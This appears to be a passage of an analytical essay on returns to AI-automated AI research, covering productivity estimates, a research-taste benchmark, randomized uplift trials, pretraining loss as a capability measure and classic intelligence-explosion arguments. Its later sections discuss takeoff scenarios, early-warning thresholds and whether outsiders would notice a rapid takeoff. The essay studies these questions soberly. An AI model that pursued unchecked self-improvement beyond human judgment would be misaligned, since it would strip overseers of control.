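| Code per person since 2021–2024 | 8 times | 0.33 |
| Code per person since late 2025 | 3.2 times | 0.60 |
| Researcher productivity | 2.8 times | 0.67 |
| Productivity and computing power, if computing power stays fixed | 1.77 times | 1.2 |
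| Productivity and computing power, if computing power triples | 2.9 times | 0.65 |

None of these figures is the true return. All five rows compare research input with the speed of progress, whereas the parameter r from the growth models compares input with the improvement itself. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company that doubles its input may keep progressing at the same speed, which would appear here as a return of zero even though its models kept improving. The code figures are also per person, so they leave out any growth in staff.

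### Better experiments

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems design experiments and learn from the results, which is closer to research ability than code is. The AI being tested decides what to try, and the same separate coding agent always carries out the experiments, so a system can't score well just by programming well. The eight tasks resemble real AI research, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a powerful chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

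Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, at least two on each, and the benchmark uses the best human attempt as its standard. A system that matches an expert's score with half the experimental computing power counts as having twice the expert's research taste. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best expert, though possibly only slightly.

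If experiments limit progress, this kind of ability would ease the limit by getting more research out of the same chips. But it is only part of research taste. The benchmark supplies the research problem, and choosing a problem worth solving may be harder.

Whether the leading models' progress on TasteVal has sped up depends on the measure. Their efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But measured by their final scores, performance kept doubling every 14.6 months.

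When scores level off, a model's gains in score can shrink while its gains in efficiency grow. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 hours of computing, 64 after 20 hours and 65 after 40. A model that improves from 60 to 64 gains four points, which would take the expert 10 more hours of computing. Improving from 64 to 65 adds only one point, but that point would take the expert another 20 hours. Efficiency seems the more useful measure for someone short of chips, but the score should matter more to someone who needs a result that no amount of extra computing would have produced.

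### How to measure the return

Experiments are much more informative here than graphs of usage. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

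Random assignment avoids several problems with the company figures. Both groups do the same task, and the better researchers could all end up with the better model only by chance. The results also don't depend on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

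Calculating the return requires dividing the speedup by the improvement in the model. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index. If Fable 5 were ten points above Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 would be a gain of 6% per point, well below the threshold. If it were only four points above, the gain would be 16% per point. Both gaps are hypothetical, and the return can't be calculated without the actual one. Making one script run faster is also only part of AI research.

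A proper measurement would repeat the test over several generations of models and over whole projects, including the wait for experiments. It would also vary computing power separately from the model. For instance, some teams could get the newest model and the usual number of chips, while others got an older model and twice as many chips. Companies would then have to record how much the resulting research improved the next model, because the pilot measures only how a better model speeds up research.

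Interruptions in access to a model could provide some of this evidence without an experiment. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August over security concerns, and the computing power allocated to work on models of that class fell by 59% the following week. But researchers quickly shifted about 85% of the lost work to other models, so progress during a restriction would be weak evidence of how much the restricted model had been contributing.

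### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Estimates of returns can depend as much on how capability is measured as on how input is measured. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies all track pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training teaches it to reason and follow instructions. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from this prediction.

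Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a language model's loss, also called log-perplexity. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the actual next word, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These differences in loss look small. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a typical probability of 37%, compared with 47% at a loss of 0.76.

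Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022. Since February 2026, it has been falling by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

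The two figures for progress, twice as fast and seven times as fast, describe different companies, but much of the disagreement could come from the scales used to measure it. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Lowering loss from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but 40% if it is 0.7.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and several objections. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the examples:

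| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than the other three models, whose losses are nearly equal. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, and well above GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, while their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

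Kaplan also objects that companies could change their loss figures by adjusting their training or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. These objections mainly concern using loss as a limit. For measuring returns, another difficulty is that a graph of loss without computing power on the horizontal axis doesn't show whether a fall came from better ideas or more chips, and only a fall from better ideas is evidence about the return on research. Raschka touches on this in wishing for the same graph with computing power on that axis.

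Loss remains a good check on the narrower question of whether pretraining had run out of improvements by 2026, and it clearly had not, whatever the scale. But a return calculated from loss would leave out research that improved o1 and o3, while one calculated from the index would mix pretraining with everything that came after it.

### The classic assumptions against the evidence

Good's second step, that designing machines is an intellectual activity and so something a machine could do, has held up very well. AI does much of the coding, monitoring and troubleshooting in AI research, and on TasteVal it designs experiments more efficiently than experts. It does this without far surpassing people at everything, so Chalmers's version, which is based on programming ability, now seems to describe better how the process would start.

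AI has also begun to feed back into AI research. Yudkowsky's 2008 example of a weak feedback loop was better computers helping Intel's engineers, which he guessed gave a speedup of about 6%. If METR is right about AI's share, the speedup at Anthropic is about 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's skeptical "fizzle".

The evidence gives less support to the scenario in which a stupid AI becomes superhuman within a week, unnoticed. AI systems became useful researchers gradually, over years in which companies sold them to the public and published their scores. The acceleration METR measured amounts to about two years of progress in one year. Yudkowsky had already stopped insisting on a timescale of weeks. A very fast phase could still come later, but it would start from systems that people are already watching closely.

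Outsiders may not be able to follow AI progress closely, because the strongest models and much of the evidence are inside the companies. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop whose participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but still counted automated AI research as a possible source of major strategic surprise. It is much more plausible that outsiders would notice a takeoff four months late than that nobody would notice it.

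Nobody has yet tested what happens to returns when AI systems do research without people. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. Their judgment may be holding the agents back, so that removing it would speed up the research, or the agents' work may be worthless without it. Figures from teams of people and AI can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

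METR's doubling also doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. It comes from comparing two periods, so a single lasting increase in speed would look much the same. Mowshowitz concludes from the report that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Even full automation wouldn't quickly show whether returns are high enough for an explosion. In the earlier growth model, the first two doublings of software efficiency took 22.4 months in total with r = 1.2, which leads to an explosion, and 25.8 months with r = 0.8, where progress slows down forever. After two years of fully automated research, the two paths would be less than four months apart.
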